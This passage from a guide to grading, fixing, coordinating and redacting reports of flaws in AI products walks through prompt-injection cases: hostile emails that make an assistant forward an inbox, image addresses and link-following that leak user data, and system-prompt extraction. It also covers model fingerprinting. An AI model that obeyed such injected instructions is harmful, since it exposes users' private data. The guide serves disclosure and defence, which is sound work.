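| The model gives false information | P4 | A content issue, with no severity grade |

Microsoft doesn't treat system prompt leaks as a cybersecurity risk. This is more convincing than the opposite view, because Bugcrowd already has a P1 category for any secret key that leaks with the prompt. Anthropic takes the same position as Microsoft and publishes its own system prompts.

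The shop's email flaw shows how grading works in practice. Under CVSS version 3.1, a triager could reasonably choose:

- **Attack vector: network.** The attacker sends an email from anywhere.
- **Attack complexity: low.** The attack needs no unusual conditions.
- **Privileges required: none.** The attacker has no account with the shop.
- **User interaction: required.** The customer has to ask for a summary.
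- **Scope: unchanged.** The damage stays within the same system.
- **Confidentiality: high.** The whole inbox could leak.
- **Integrity and availability: none.** The attack deletes and blocks nothing.

These choices give 6.5, which is Medium. Another triager might choose high complexity on the grounds that the attacker can't control the model's randomness, which lowers the score to 5.3. A third might treat the assistant and the mailbox as separate systems, which changes the scope and raises the score to 7.4, which is High. Under Microsoft's table, the same flaw is Important because the customer has to ask for the summary. If the assistant summarised new mail automatically, Microsoft's rating would be Critical and the original CVSS score would rise to 7.5.

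Trained analysts also disagree over CVSS, even for conventional flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/07/2026* (2026) compares GitHub's scoring choices with those of government analysts. They matched on 266 of the 320 choices sampled (83.1%). In one mismatch, GitHub decided that a local attacker needed no privileges, while the government's analysts thought that being on the machine usually implied having some. A researcher who disputes a grade will get further by naming the choice that seems wrong than by asking for a higher score.

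### Grading jailbreaks

CVSS suits jailbreaks badly because the harm may come from what the attacker learns, not from a system they break into. The lack of a better scale became a public problem in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Anthropic then found several less capable models could reproduce the results.

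Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
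- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

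Because of the first question, the grade depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, this would have been a large gain because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the gain would be zero because every scanner detects it.

A technique scores zero on the discoverability question if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, and gets the full score once it is public. That makes sense as a measure of current danger, but if bounties depended on it, researchers would earn less for keeping a technique secret. An owner that uses the scale for payment should leave this question out.

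CJS also measures something different from Microsoft's table. The shop's email flaw would probably be CJS-0, because it gives the attacker someone's emails but no new hacking ability. Resilient Cyber's author, who belongs to a separate AI scoring project at OWASP, adds that the scale needs to account for where the model runs. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

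A published scale doesn't settle who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that laboratories grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play down the results. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and says that laboratories listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals. A laboratory could overrule an expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. This would be a modest burden for a large laboratory, and the published figures would reveal systematic undergrading.

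### Fixing the application or fixing the model

An owner can repair the software around the model or try to change how the model responds. For the shop's email flaw, repairs to the application might include:

- **Permissions.** The assistant can read only the email that the customer has opened, and cannot send anything until the customer approves it.
- **Authentication.** The server behind the assistant refuses requests from anyone who hasn't logged in. This would not stop the hostile email, but it fixes the separate problem of strangers using the shop's account.
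- **Output handling.** The chat window treats the model's answer as plain text, and does not run code in it or load images from unknown addresses.

Image loading matters because an attacker can get a model to write an image address that contains stolen data. When the chat window tries to display the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

Anthropic repaired one flaw in Claude by changing the application. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that had come from a search or an earlier page, so an attacker could not just tell Claude to visit an address containing the user's secrets. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got round this restriction. Paul's website offered Claude links for individual letters, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following them.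 Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which closed that route however persuasive the website was.

Application rules can have gaps too. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its assistant could load images, but the approved list still included an expired web address. According to Willison, researchers registered that address and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on outgoing links. The approved list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own file-upload service, and researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account there.

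Application repairs have the advantage that engineers can test them without relying on the model's behaviour. The shop can temporarily replace the model with a short program that always issues the command to forward the inbox. If the application blocks that command unless the customer approves it, the protection works even when an attacker fully controls the model. An outside researcher can't replace the model, but can ask the assistant to send a harmless test email and check whether it is sent without approval.

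Filters and retraining are harder to verify. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Resilient Cyber, it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the US government's CAISI confirmed the result. Most companies get no such outside check, and this one covered only the reported technique. Also in June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

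Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That standard suits the shop's email flaw, because the owner can remove the assistant's permission to send email. It is less helpful for a jailbreak, where the answer itself is harmful and there may be no permission to remove. The main options are then filters and retraining, which may work faster than companies suggest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

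One report can also need several repairs. TechRadar described three flaws that researchers at Oasis found in Claude, which together led from a hidden prompt to data theft. Anthropic had fixed one and was still working on the other two, so a single label can't describe the status of the report. GitLab scores each new flaw in a chain separately, then scores their combined effect and uses the combined score to set the bounty.

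### Disputes over closed reports

In August 2025 two researchers reported that a shopping chatbot's answers could run code in the customer's browser. The code could steal a login token, which gave access to the customer's name, home address, phone numbers and partial card details. But the victim had to paste the hostile text into the chat themselves. The researchers suggested that an attacker could post the text on a forum and claim that it unlocked discounts, which was plausible because the chatbot did give out discount codes. The programme closed the report as informative the next day because the attack required user interaction.

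That reason is too broad, because both CVSS and Microsoft's table cover flaws that need some action by the victim, with a lower grade. The programme could fairly have given this flaw a low grade, since people rarely paste a block of strange text into a chatbot, and Bugcrowd's 2025 taxonomy gave most attacks of this kind its lowest priority. It would still have been wrong to leave the flaw in place, because engineers know how to stop a web page from running code in a chatbot's answers. The flaw could also become much more serious if the chatbot ever started to read product reviews, because an attacker could then plant the text there.

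In a different dispute, Anthropic paid no bounty for Paul's report, saying it had already found the flaw internally. Paying for flaws that staff already know about would be expensive, but a researcher can't check what a company knew, and the company saves money by saying it knew. Anthropic's answer also raises an awkward question about how long users had been exposed while it worked on a fix.

Aonan Guan's dispute with Anthropic was easier to check. On 3 April 2026, Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which is meant to limit what the agent can do. According to *Even Claude agrees*, a news article on the dispute, Anthropic replied that it had already fixed the flaw and pointed to a public code change released on 31 March, so anyone could compare the dates. A company with private code could offer similar proof by showing the researcher the date and title of its internal ticket, with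 sensitive details masked. GitLab goes further and gives the reporter of a duplicate a link to the existing issue.

Some companies publish lists of known problems instead. For its Antigravity coding tool, Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that could not earn a bounty. Attackers can also use these lists to find weaknesses, so they are better suited to problems that are already widely known than to newly discovered ones.

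In other disputes, the two sides agree on the facts but not on where the security boundary lies. The security company Tego AI reported in July 2026 that a project's files could make Claude Code expose other files on a developer's computer. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" because the user had clicked to trust the project's folder, according to *Tego AI Discloses Second Claude Flaw in a Week*, a Tego press release in the Winchester Sun. Repeating the attack cannot settle that disagreement. It is more useful to ask whether an ordinary developer would expect that click to expose files outside the folder.

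Researchers sometimes accuse companies of rejecting a report and then quietly fixing the flaw. In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), a researcher says that Google labelled a data leak in its Gemini model "intended behaviour" and later patched it. The post is weak evidence because the researcher wrote parts of it with Gemini's help and included a fictional timeline as a joke. The researcher reports that the prompt stopped working, but a routine model update could have had the same effect. Repeated tests from before and after the change, with dates and model versions, would make a stronger case.

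If a new report shows that GitLab staff wrongly closed an earlier one, they reopen the first report and pay the second researcher for drawing attention to it. The payment is $100 for a low-severity flaw and equals GitLab's initial triage bounty for more serious ones. This gives researchers a reason to report a flaw again when they suspect that triagers missed it the first time.

### Machine-written reports

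Language models also write bug reports, and a model can invent a flaw and a convincing transcript faster than a triager can read them. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, cites a 210% rise in valid AI-related reports, but that figure covers real flaws in AI systems, whether a person or a model wrote the reports, so it does not measure fabricated ones.

False reports about model behaviour take especially long to disprove. A triager can refute a false claim that a server accepts requests without a login by sending one request. If the claim is that a prompt injection works one time in ten, the triager needs 29 failures in a row to rule that out with 95% confidence, which takes almost an hour and a half at three minutes per attempt. Twenty such reports could use up most of a triager's working week and delay the response to a report of a real data leak.

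The shop can avoid much of this work by checking its logs before it tries the attack. It can search for the reported conversation by time and test account, and an invented one won't be there. The search takes a few minutes and doesn't penalise a researcher who found a real flaw and used a model to write clearer English. A ban on machine-written text would turn that researcher away and be hard to enforce.

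Owners can also automate part of the triage, as GitLab does for medium- and low-severity reports to give its engineers more time for urgent ones. If the automated triager is a language model, reports about prompt injection are risky to process because they contain text designed to hijack a model. Such a system should be able to sort reports but not close them or approve payments. GitLab's staff take a similar precaution by writing their own test code instead of running what the researcher sent.

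## Whom to tell when the flaw belongs to a supplier or affects several products

The company that receives a report may not be able to fix the flaw. Suppose the online shop now rents its proxy from a gateway company instead of running its own. A researcher in the shop's private programme then finds three flaws.

| Flaw | Who can repair it | What the shop can do meanwhile | Who else may be at risk |
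|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's endpoint accepts requests from strangers, who run up the shop's bill | The gateway company, or the shop if it left a security setting off | Set a spending limit or switch the chatbot off | The gateway's other customers |
| The chatbot can refund an order to someone who didn't place it | The shop | Turn off refunds | Usually nobody |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in an email | The model supplier, though perhaps only in part | Stop the chatbot from sending email | Other products built on the same model, and perhaps on rival models |

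A researcher can't always tell from outside who is at fault. It can help to repeat the hidden-instruction test in the supplier's own chat product, if the supplier's rules allow it. If the attack works there too, the shop's software is not the only cause. The researcher should not test the endpoints of the gateway's other customers, because the shop's invitation does not cover them, but the gateway company can check them itself.

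### How flaws spread between companies

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two kinds of supply chain. In a vertical chain, many products contain the same faulty component. Its maker writes the fix, and the other companies have to install it. In a horizontal chain, several companies have the same weakness in products they built separately, so each has to write its own fix. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, uses related terms in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The model supplier is "upstream", the shop is "downstream", and two competing model suppliers are "peers".

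The open endpoint is a vertical problem, and a fairly easy one, because the gateway company can correct its server once for every customer. Phones used to be much harder to fix. CERT/CC describes how a fix for Android might have to pass from a software library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and the network carrier, and each step made it less likely to reach the phone's owner in time.

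A model update can also spread slowly if the supplier lets customers stay on an older version. FIRST gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers fixed a flaw in June 2015 that nobody recognised as a security problem until May 2016. Companies that had installed the whole new release were protected from it 11 months before those that copied only the labelled security fixes. A supplier that makes its model more resistant to hidden instructions should therefore tell customers that the update improves security, or they may see no reason to hurry.

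The refund flaw is normally the shop's alone, but other products could share it if the shop copied its code from a tutorial. CERT/CC once found more than 23,000 Android apps that handled encrypted connections unsafely, partly because their developers had made the same mistakes. It had to deal with thousands of vendors.

CERT/CC considers horizontal flaws rare in conventional software. They are probably more common in language models, since the same hostile wording often works on models from competing companies. Telling only one of those companies can leave the others vulnerable for years. FIRST cites as an example httpoxy, a flaw in the way many web servers passed information to programs. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it several times, but nobody checked the full range of affected software until an exploit appeared in 2016. The investigation that followed led to 14 CVE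 identifiers.

### When a researcher may not warn the supplier

The non-disclosure terms of a private programme normally treat the gateway company and the model supplier as outsiders, even when the faulty product is theirs. Even if everyone followed the rules, the shop could stop its chatbot from sending email, close the report as resolved and tell nobody. Other shops that use the same model would remain vulnerable.

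The AI laboratories' own bounties can have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an Anthropic rule that forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks "outside of the Program without express consent". They think it is unclear whether someone bound by such terms may warn a second laboratory that the jailbreak also works on its model. Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected companies, and Anthropic could add the same permission to its biological and chemical bounty. A confidential warning to another laboratory's safety team might prevent the use of a dangerous prompt without making it public.

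A non-disclosure agreement can still bind a researcher who goes to a coordinator. CERT/CC warns researchers to check whether one applies, and to consider the legal implications, before reporting anything to it. A researcher in the shop's programme therefore has to start with the shop.

**The owner forwards the report.** This is usually best for the open endpoint and the model's behaviour. The shop is a paying customer of the gateway company, so it has a support contact and can supply account logs the researcher has never seen. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or say publicly which AI services they use.

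If the shop forwards the report, its staff might summarise a careful report in two vague sentences or send it to a general customer service address. The researcher can reduce that risk by writing a separate page for the supplier and asking when the shop sent it. The page would give the model version, test conditions and success rate, but not the shop's name. FIRST advises companies to set up contacts with their suppliers in advance and to keep track of the outside components they use. A shop needs this record if its gateway switches between models automatically, because otherwise it may not know whose model gave the answer.

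**The researcher asks for permission.** This makes sense if the supplier is likely to have technical questions that the shop can't answer. A narrow request is easier to grant than a general release from confidentiality. The researcher might ask to send the hostile email and the test results to one named supplier, on condition that neither side publishes them. The shop should give its consent in the report. If it refuses or ignores the request, the researcher is still bound by confidentiality.

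A researcher who suspects, before submitting a report, that the flaw is in the model might reproduce the behaviour in their own account with the supplier and report it to the supplier. The shop's terms may not clearly cover this second test, so it is safer to ask the shop first, without describing the target to anyone else. The supplier may also exclude this kind of behaviour from its bounty.

FIRST recommends a coordinator when a flaw affects several companies, when one of them is hard to reach, or when the parties disagree about the technical facts. The shop can bring in the coordinator itself, which avoids any question about the researcher's confidentiality. For the open endpoint, a coordinator would probably add delay, since one call to the gateway company should be enough.

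Coordination becomes much harder as the number of companies grows. Eight companies dealing directly with one another need 28 lines of communication, but only eight if they all go through a coordinator. CERT/CC notes that bounties help individual vendors, but cases involving many vendors remain difficult. Even an experienced coordinator is almost certain either to miss a downstream company or to keep some vendors waiting while others finish their fixes. CERT/CC therefore suggests considering a shorter embargo for larger cases. A shorter embargo can seem unfair to the slowest company, but a longer one keeps the other companies' users waiting.

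### CERT/CC and two shared jailbreaks

CERT/CC has already coordinated a case of this kind. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, reported by different people, that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. It lists eight affected services for the first, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven for the second.

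CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC named Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but its list of vendor responses has no entry for Microsoft.

The CERT/CC notice includes a response only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and said that its model had invented the "system prompt" in the example. The notice lists no statement from the other six companies, yet it also reports that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. Some companies may have answered privately, but a reader can't tell which ones had fixed the problem.

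The case shows that an established coordinator can warn competing AI companies and publish without waiting for all of them to reply. It is weaker evidence that coordination gets jailbreaks fixed, because the notice contains no test results from before and after the changes. CERT/CC also rated the two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. Deciding what to publish would have been harder if the jailbreaks had reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon.

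### What FLARE-AI found about existing reporting systems

A researcher who is free to warn several companies still has to find the right reporting form for each. Longpre and colleagues studied this problem before they built FLARE-AI, a system for sending one report to many recipients. They compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other eight belong to security coordinators, incident databases and other organisations.

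Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academic researchers, nine worked for AI developers, and the others came from safety groups, coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms and policy or standards bodies. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The study identified five design problems:

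1. **Channels are hard to find and understand.** Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. It was often unclear whether a researcher could stay anonymous or publish later.
2. **Scopes and categories do not match.** Some systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Several incident databases have their own lists of harms, so a category in one may have no equivalent in another.
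3. **Forms collect different information.** A report that satisfies one company may lack details that another needs, and the researcher has to fill in a new form each time.
4. **Recipients rarely share reports.** If the first company tells nobody, the researcher has to contact every other affected company.
5. **Few systems give guidance on illegal material.** Possessing evidence that a model can generate child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

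Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. However, public disclosure may still require the company's consent, as it does on the bounty platforms. The eight systems with a coordination process include forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could have the same flaw.

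The survey covers well-known systems, and most of the organisations consulted were North American or European. The people who conducted it also designed the proposed solution, and some of them work for CERT/CC and Google, which receive such reports. They therefore had practical knowledge, but also an interest in finding a need for the new system. Most of the comparison uses features of the forms that anyone can check.

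### How FLARE-AI routes one report to several recipients

Suppose the shop has given the researcher permission to report the hidden-instruction flaw more widely. The researcher opens FLARE-AI's form and answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. This flaw has caused no known harm, but an attacker could use it, so the form treats it as a vulnerability.

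In FLARE-AI, the researcher names the model and describes the flaw, its effects and the evidence. The software uses this information to suggest recipients, which might include the model's developer, CERT/CC and a database of AI flaws. The researcher can change the recipients, send the report, or download it without FLARE-AI keeping a copy.

Each report is in a structured format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI can convert it to suit a recipient, for example into a CERT/CC vulnerability report. The design also allows researchers to request an embargo and record when they plan to publish. Under that design, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only public information, so a database cannot defeat the embargo by publishing the full report immediately.

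The expert consultation led to some sensible changes. An early version of the form asked reporters to identify "policy violations", which could sound like a confession that they had broken a company's rules, so it now refers to "potential" violations. The designers also made contact details optional, added an "unknown" answer for people who can't identify the model, and separated harm to an individual from harm to society.

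A researcher in a private programme could breach confidentiality several times at once by sending a report to all the suggested recipients. It would be safer to download the report, show it to the shop and agree on the recipients before sending anything. FLARE-AI makes it easier to contact several companies, but the researcher still needs the shop's permission to do so.

The public version of the reporting system is less complete than the design. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July as a demonstration. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), routing was not yet fully active, and the system could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. They estimated that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or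 more, so even the file might save time if recipients accept it.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one of the recipients connected to FLARE-AI is VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it warrants further work, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notices. VINCE is probably FLARE-AI's most useful connection for flaws that affect several products, because a coordinator can look for affected companies that the researcher has missed.

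Neither account gives the number of reports submitted since the release or of flaws companies fixed as a result. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. The design addresses the problems reported in the survey well, but its practical value is still unknown.

### A clearing house for jailbreak reports

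Submitting a report through a form doesn't guarantee that the laboratory will answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to handle such cases.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already called for a central organisation to triage and coordinate reports of AI flaws. The newer proposal concentrates on jailbreaks and gives the clearing house four functions:

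- It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, check submitters' identities and set suitable confidentiality terms.
- It would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with outside specialists to judge whether an answer was dangerous.
- It would notify all affected laboratories and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and help laboratories share fixes.
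- After the embargo it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the laboratories, and release figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each laboratory took to fix them.

The main advantage over a laboratory's own bounty is that no single company could keep the finding from the others. A researcher would also need to negotiate only one agreement.

Laboratories may already share some information about flaws in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the laboratories to use this channel heavily and to publish how much they use it, which would help outsiders judge whether a new organisation is necessary. But sharing among developers does not give an outside researcher anywhere to report a flaw, or guarantee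 that a shop renting one of their models will hear about it.

The more organisations receive a report, the more likely it is to leak. As an illustration, if each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with eight organisations and 64% with 50. FIRST recognises that confidentiality is hard to maintain when many vendors are involved. For such cases it suggests an early limited disclosure, which might name the affected product and the worst possible effect.

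A clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for several companies in one place, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues raise this concern about centralised reporting, and FLARE-AI partly avoids it by not storing reports centrally. A clearing house would have to store them if it graded findings and followed up on fixes. It could limit the damage by sending the full prompt only to laboratories whose models it affects, giving governments a summary unless they need more, and deleting dangerous answers once specialists have assessed them.

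The clearing house should also limit what it accepts, or it could spend most of its time on minor problems such as rude answers. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, sets out a useful test in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of a security flaw if the flaw is reproducible and widely considered undesirable, could help attackers cause harm in the near term, and has a feasible technical fix. It counts universal jailbreaks among these flaws but puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate category.

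A laboratory that receives a detailed warning may later have to explain in court why it did not act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this risk may give laboratories a reason to leave reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned that written records of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, but they do not show that liability explains any particular failure to reply.

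An independent, dated notice would make it harder for a laboratory to claim ignorance. That is good for the public but may discourage laboratories from joining a voluntary clearing house. Automatic reports to governments could also discourage them, especially after the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5. Lawmakers could help by preventing a laboratory's prompt, documented response from being used against it, while leaving it liable if it ignored the warning. Without such a rule, the clearing house might attract mainly the laboratories that already respond well.

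The proposal includes no budget. The clearing house would need money for bounties, secure systems, year-round staff, and biologists, chemists and security specialists to check the most dangerous findings. It seems fair for the laboratories to fund it, since they would benefit from the reports, but this could give them influence over the grades. Fixed annual fees would be safer than payments for each case, and the laboratories should not be able to withdraw their money because they disliked a result.

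Extending CERT/CC's work might be cheaper than starting again, because it already has the contacts and procedures for multi-party cases, but it would need more expertise in judging dangerous biological or chemical answers. Government backing doesn't guarantee success. The US government has its own AI-powered clearing house for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the promises made for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

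Allowing researchers to warn other affected suppliers would take much less work than creating a new institution. Laboratories could add this permission to their bounty agreements now, and shops could add it to their private programmes. It could cover only confidential warnings to companies whose products have the same flaw, and require the researcher to leave out the programme owner's name.

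## Hiding the identities of affected parties

Redacting a report means removing or masking details so that it doesn't reveal a party, a person or a usable attack. For example, a researcher might warn a model supplier about a flaw but leave out the name of the affected shop. A public write-up needs more redaction than a private warning because attackers can read it too.

Hiding who was affected and hiding how the attack works are separate tasks. For example, a write-up might describe a hostile email that worked against a shop's AI assistant. If it leaves out the shop's name but prints the email in full, nobody learns that the shop was vulnerable, but anyone can try the email on other assistants. Naming the shop and leaving out the email shows attackers where to look, though they still have to work out the method themselves.

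| Detail removed | Who benefits | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's name | The shop, and its customers while the flaw remains | Customers can't tell whether the flaw affected them |
| The supplier's name | The supplier, and sometimes the shop | Other businesses can't tell whether they rent the same faulty service |
| Customers' data | The customers | Almost nothing |
| The researcher's name | The researcher, who may fear a lawsuit or harassment | The author's track record, which helps in judging the claim |
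| The working prompt | Users of every product with the same weakness | The means to repeat the test |

### Why an anonymous account still needs permission

Removing a company's name does not give a researcher the right to publish. Researchers who join one of HackerOne's private programmes agree to keep both the finding and the company's name confidential. A blog post about "an online retailer whose assistant forwarded emails to a stranger" or a conference talk that calls the company "a client" still discloses the bug, and the platform can impose its usual penalties for either.

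The owner should approve the redacted text itself, not just the idea of publishing. A researcher may think that "a European pharmacy chain" is vague enough, while the owner knows that only three such chains have a chat assistant.

### HackerOne's redaction tools

HackerOne's *Limiting Disclosed Information* describes three ways a programme owner can limit what a published report reveals. The first is to enter a word or phrase, which the software blacks out throughout the report. The redaction is permanent, but the owner can preview it first. The owner has to think of every version of a name, including abbreviations, web addresses and misspellings, and a text search won't find a name inside a screenshot.

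The owner can also make an attachment internal-only, so that only its own team can open it. Finally, it can choose limited disclosure, which publishes only a summary and a timeline. This is the safest of the three for attack details, because the owner chooses what to include in the summary instead of having to find what to remove. The owner can switch a published report from full to limited disclosure at any time, but this does not affect copies that readers have already saved.

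None of these tools is designed to hide which company had the flaw. HackerOne's example of a good limited disclosure is a Shopify report that names the company.

HackerOne has offered another feature that does hide the company. HackerOne's *Publishing External Vulnerabilities* explains how researchers can post flaws they found outside the platform's programmes. A researcher who enters "redact" in place of the organisation's name can publish under an organisation called "Redacted", and HackerOne removes all mentions of the real organisation and its systems.

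The conditions for using this feature seem to contradict its purpose. The organisation must have confirmed that it fixed the flaw and consented to publication. Yet HackerOne suggests the anonymous option for organisations that are slow to reply about publication or never reply, and an organisation that never replied cannot have consented. Perhaps HackerOne meant organisations that agreed in principle and then stopped answering, but a researcher would be unwise to rely on that reading. HackerOne reserves the right to remove a post if anyone reports that it broke the requirements.

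It is also unclear whether the feature still exists. HackerOne's current index of help articles omits the page that describes it, but this is weak evidence that the feature has been removed. The index also omits the page on redaction tools, and HackerOne says it has reorganised its documentation and that old links still work. Anyone who wants to use the feature should ask HackerOne's support staff first.

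### FireCompass and the open proxy

FireCompass, a company that sells automated security testing, has published an anonymized account of a flaw that its software found during a private bug bounty. The software discovered an undocumented endpoint that passed requests to a language model. It sent a test request without logging in and received an answer. It then used prompt injection to extract text from the model's hidden instructions, and found that the model did not consistently follow the restrictions stated in its replies.

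FireCompass removed the organisation's name, the web addresses and the screenshots. It kept the type of flaw, the order of the tests, a general description of the injection, and the fact that a third party hosted the endpoint. This protects the organisation well, because the remaining details would fit almost any business with an unguarded AI proxy.

But FireCompass left out several details that it could have published without helping anyone identify the company. Its account omits the date, the number of attempts, whether the programme owner accepted the report, whether anyone fixed the flaw, and whether the owner allowed FireCompass to publish.

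As a result, a reader can confirm that such a flaw is plausible but not that this one existed. The leaked instructions are especially hard to assess because language models sometimes invent a system prompt when asked for one, as DeepSeek said its model had done in the case that CERT/CC coordinated. It would have helped to know whether the owner compared the leaked text with the real prompt. The test of the model's restrictions is also weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own rules.

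FireCompass concedes that the flaw "did not directly impact the primary target organization", so the third party that hosted the endpoint probably faced most of the risk. The programme owner couldn't authorise tests on the host's servers, and FireCompass doesn't say whether the host had agreed to them or whether anyone warned it. The host's other customers have no way to find out whether they should worry.

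The account is also an advertisement. Most of it praises the product, and an offer of a free test directly follows the paragraph about redaction. The finding may still be true, but anonymity is convenient for a seller because no named company can dispute the story. The account illustrates reasonably well how a tester finds an open proxy, but it is poor evidence of how common such proxies are or how well the product works.

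Thacker (2026), in *we built a hackbot*, gives readers more to check. Thacker and a partner used an AI agent to find 126 flaws in five months. Thacker names some of the affected companies, including Western Union, whose API leaked customers' data, but describes others only as a "partner platform". A sceptical reader could ask Western Union about its flaw but would have to take Thacker's word for flaws at the unnamed companies.

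### Clues that AI products leave behind

A write-up about an AI product can identify the company without naming it. Conventional software has some of the same problems, but a write-up about an assistant may also reveal its personality, tools and way of talking, which anyone can compare with the public product.

| Clue | How a reader could use it | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | Compare it with instructions that have leaked before | "Instructions about tone and refunds" |
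| The assistant's persona name | Search for it online | "The assistant" |
| Tool names | Look for the same names in public code or on the company's website | "A tool that issues refunds" |
| Model and version | Test which companies' assistants use it | "A commercial language model" |
| Screenshots | Match the colours, icons and layout | A simple diagram |
| Quoted answers | Ask other assistants the same question and compare the replies | A paraphrase |

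Naming the model in a write-up can help readers identify the affected company, because outsiders can often work out which model an application uses. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that sends an application carefully chosen questions and analyses the answers. With as few as eight, it could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. It was designed to work even when the application adds its own hidden instructions or retrieved documents. If a write-up names the exact version, a reader could use such a tool to rule out companies that use a different one.

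The owner may not notice this. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a similar method in which a language model writes the questions. The model's instructions call for realistic requests with three to five details of the user's situation, and forbid anything that looks like a test of a model's identity. In a shop's logs, such a question would look like one from a customer with specific needs.

The model's name could help readers identify the affected company, but it is also one of the most useful details for other businesses that rent the same model. With the application owner's permission, the researcher can give the exact version to the supplier in confidence, and name the model in public only if many companies use it. Naming a small gateway company is riskier because these companies often display their customers' logos on their websites, which could give a reader a shortlist of 20 names.

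### How three clues can identify one company

Each clue may seem harmless because it fits many companies, but the numbers shrink quickly when a reader combines them. Suppose that a write-up could be about any of 1,100 programmes, roughly the number of customer programmes with AI in scope that HackerOne counted in 2025. The shares below are assumptions for the sake of the example:

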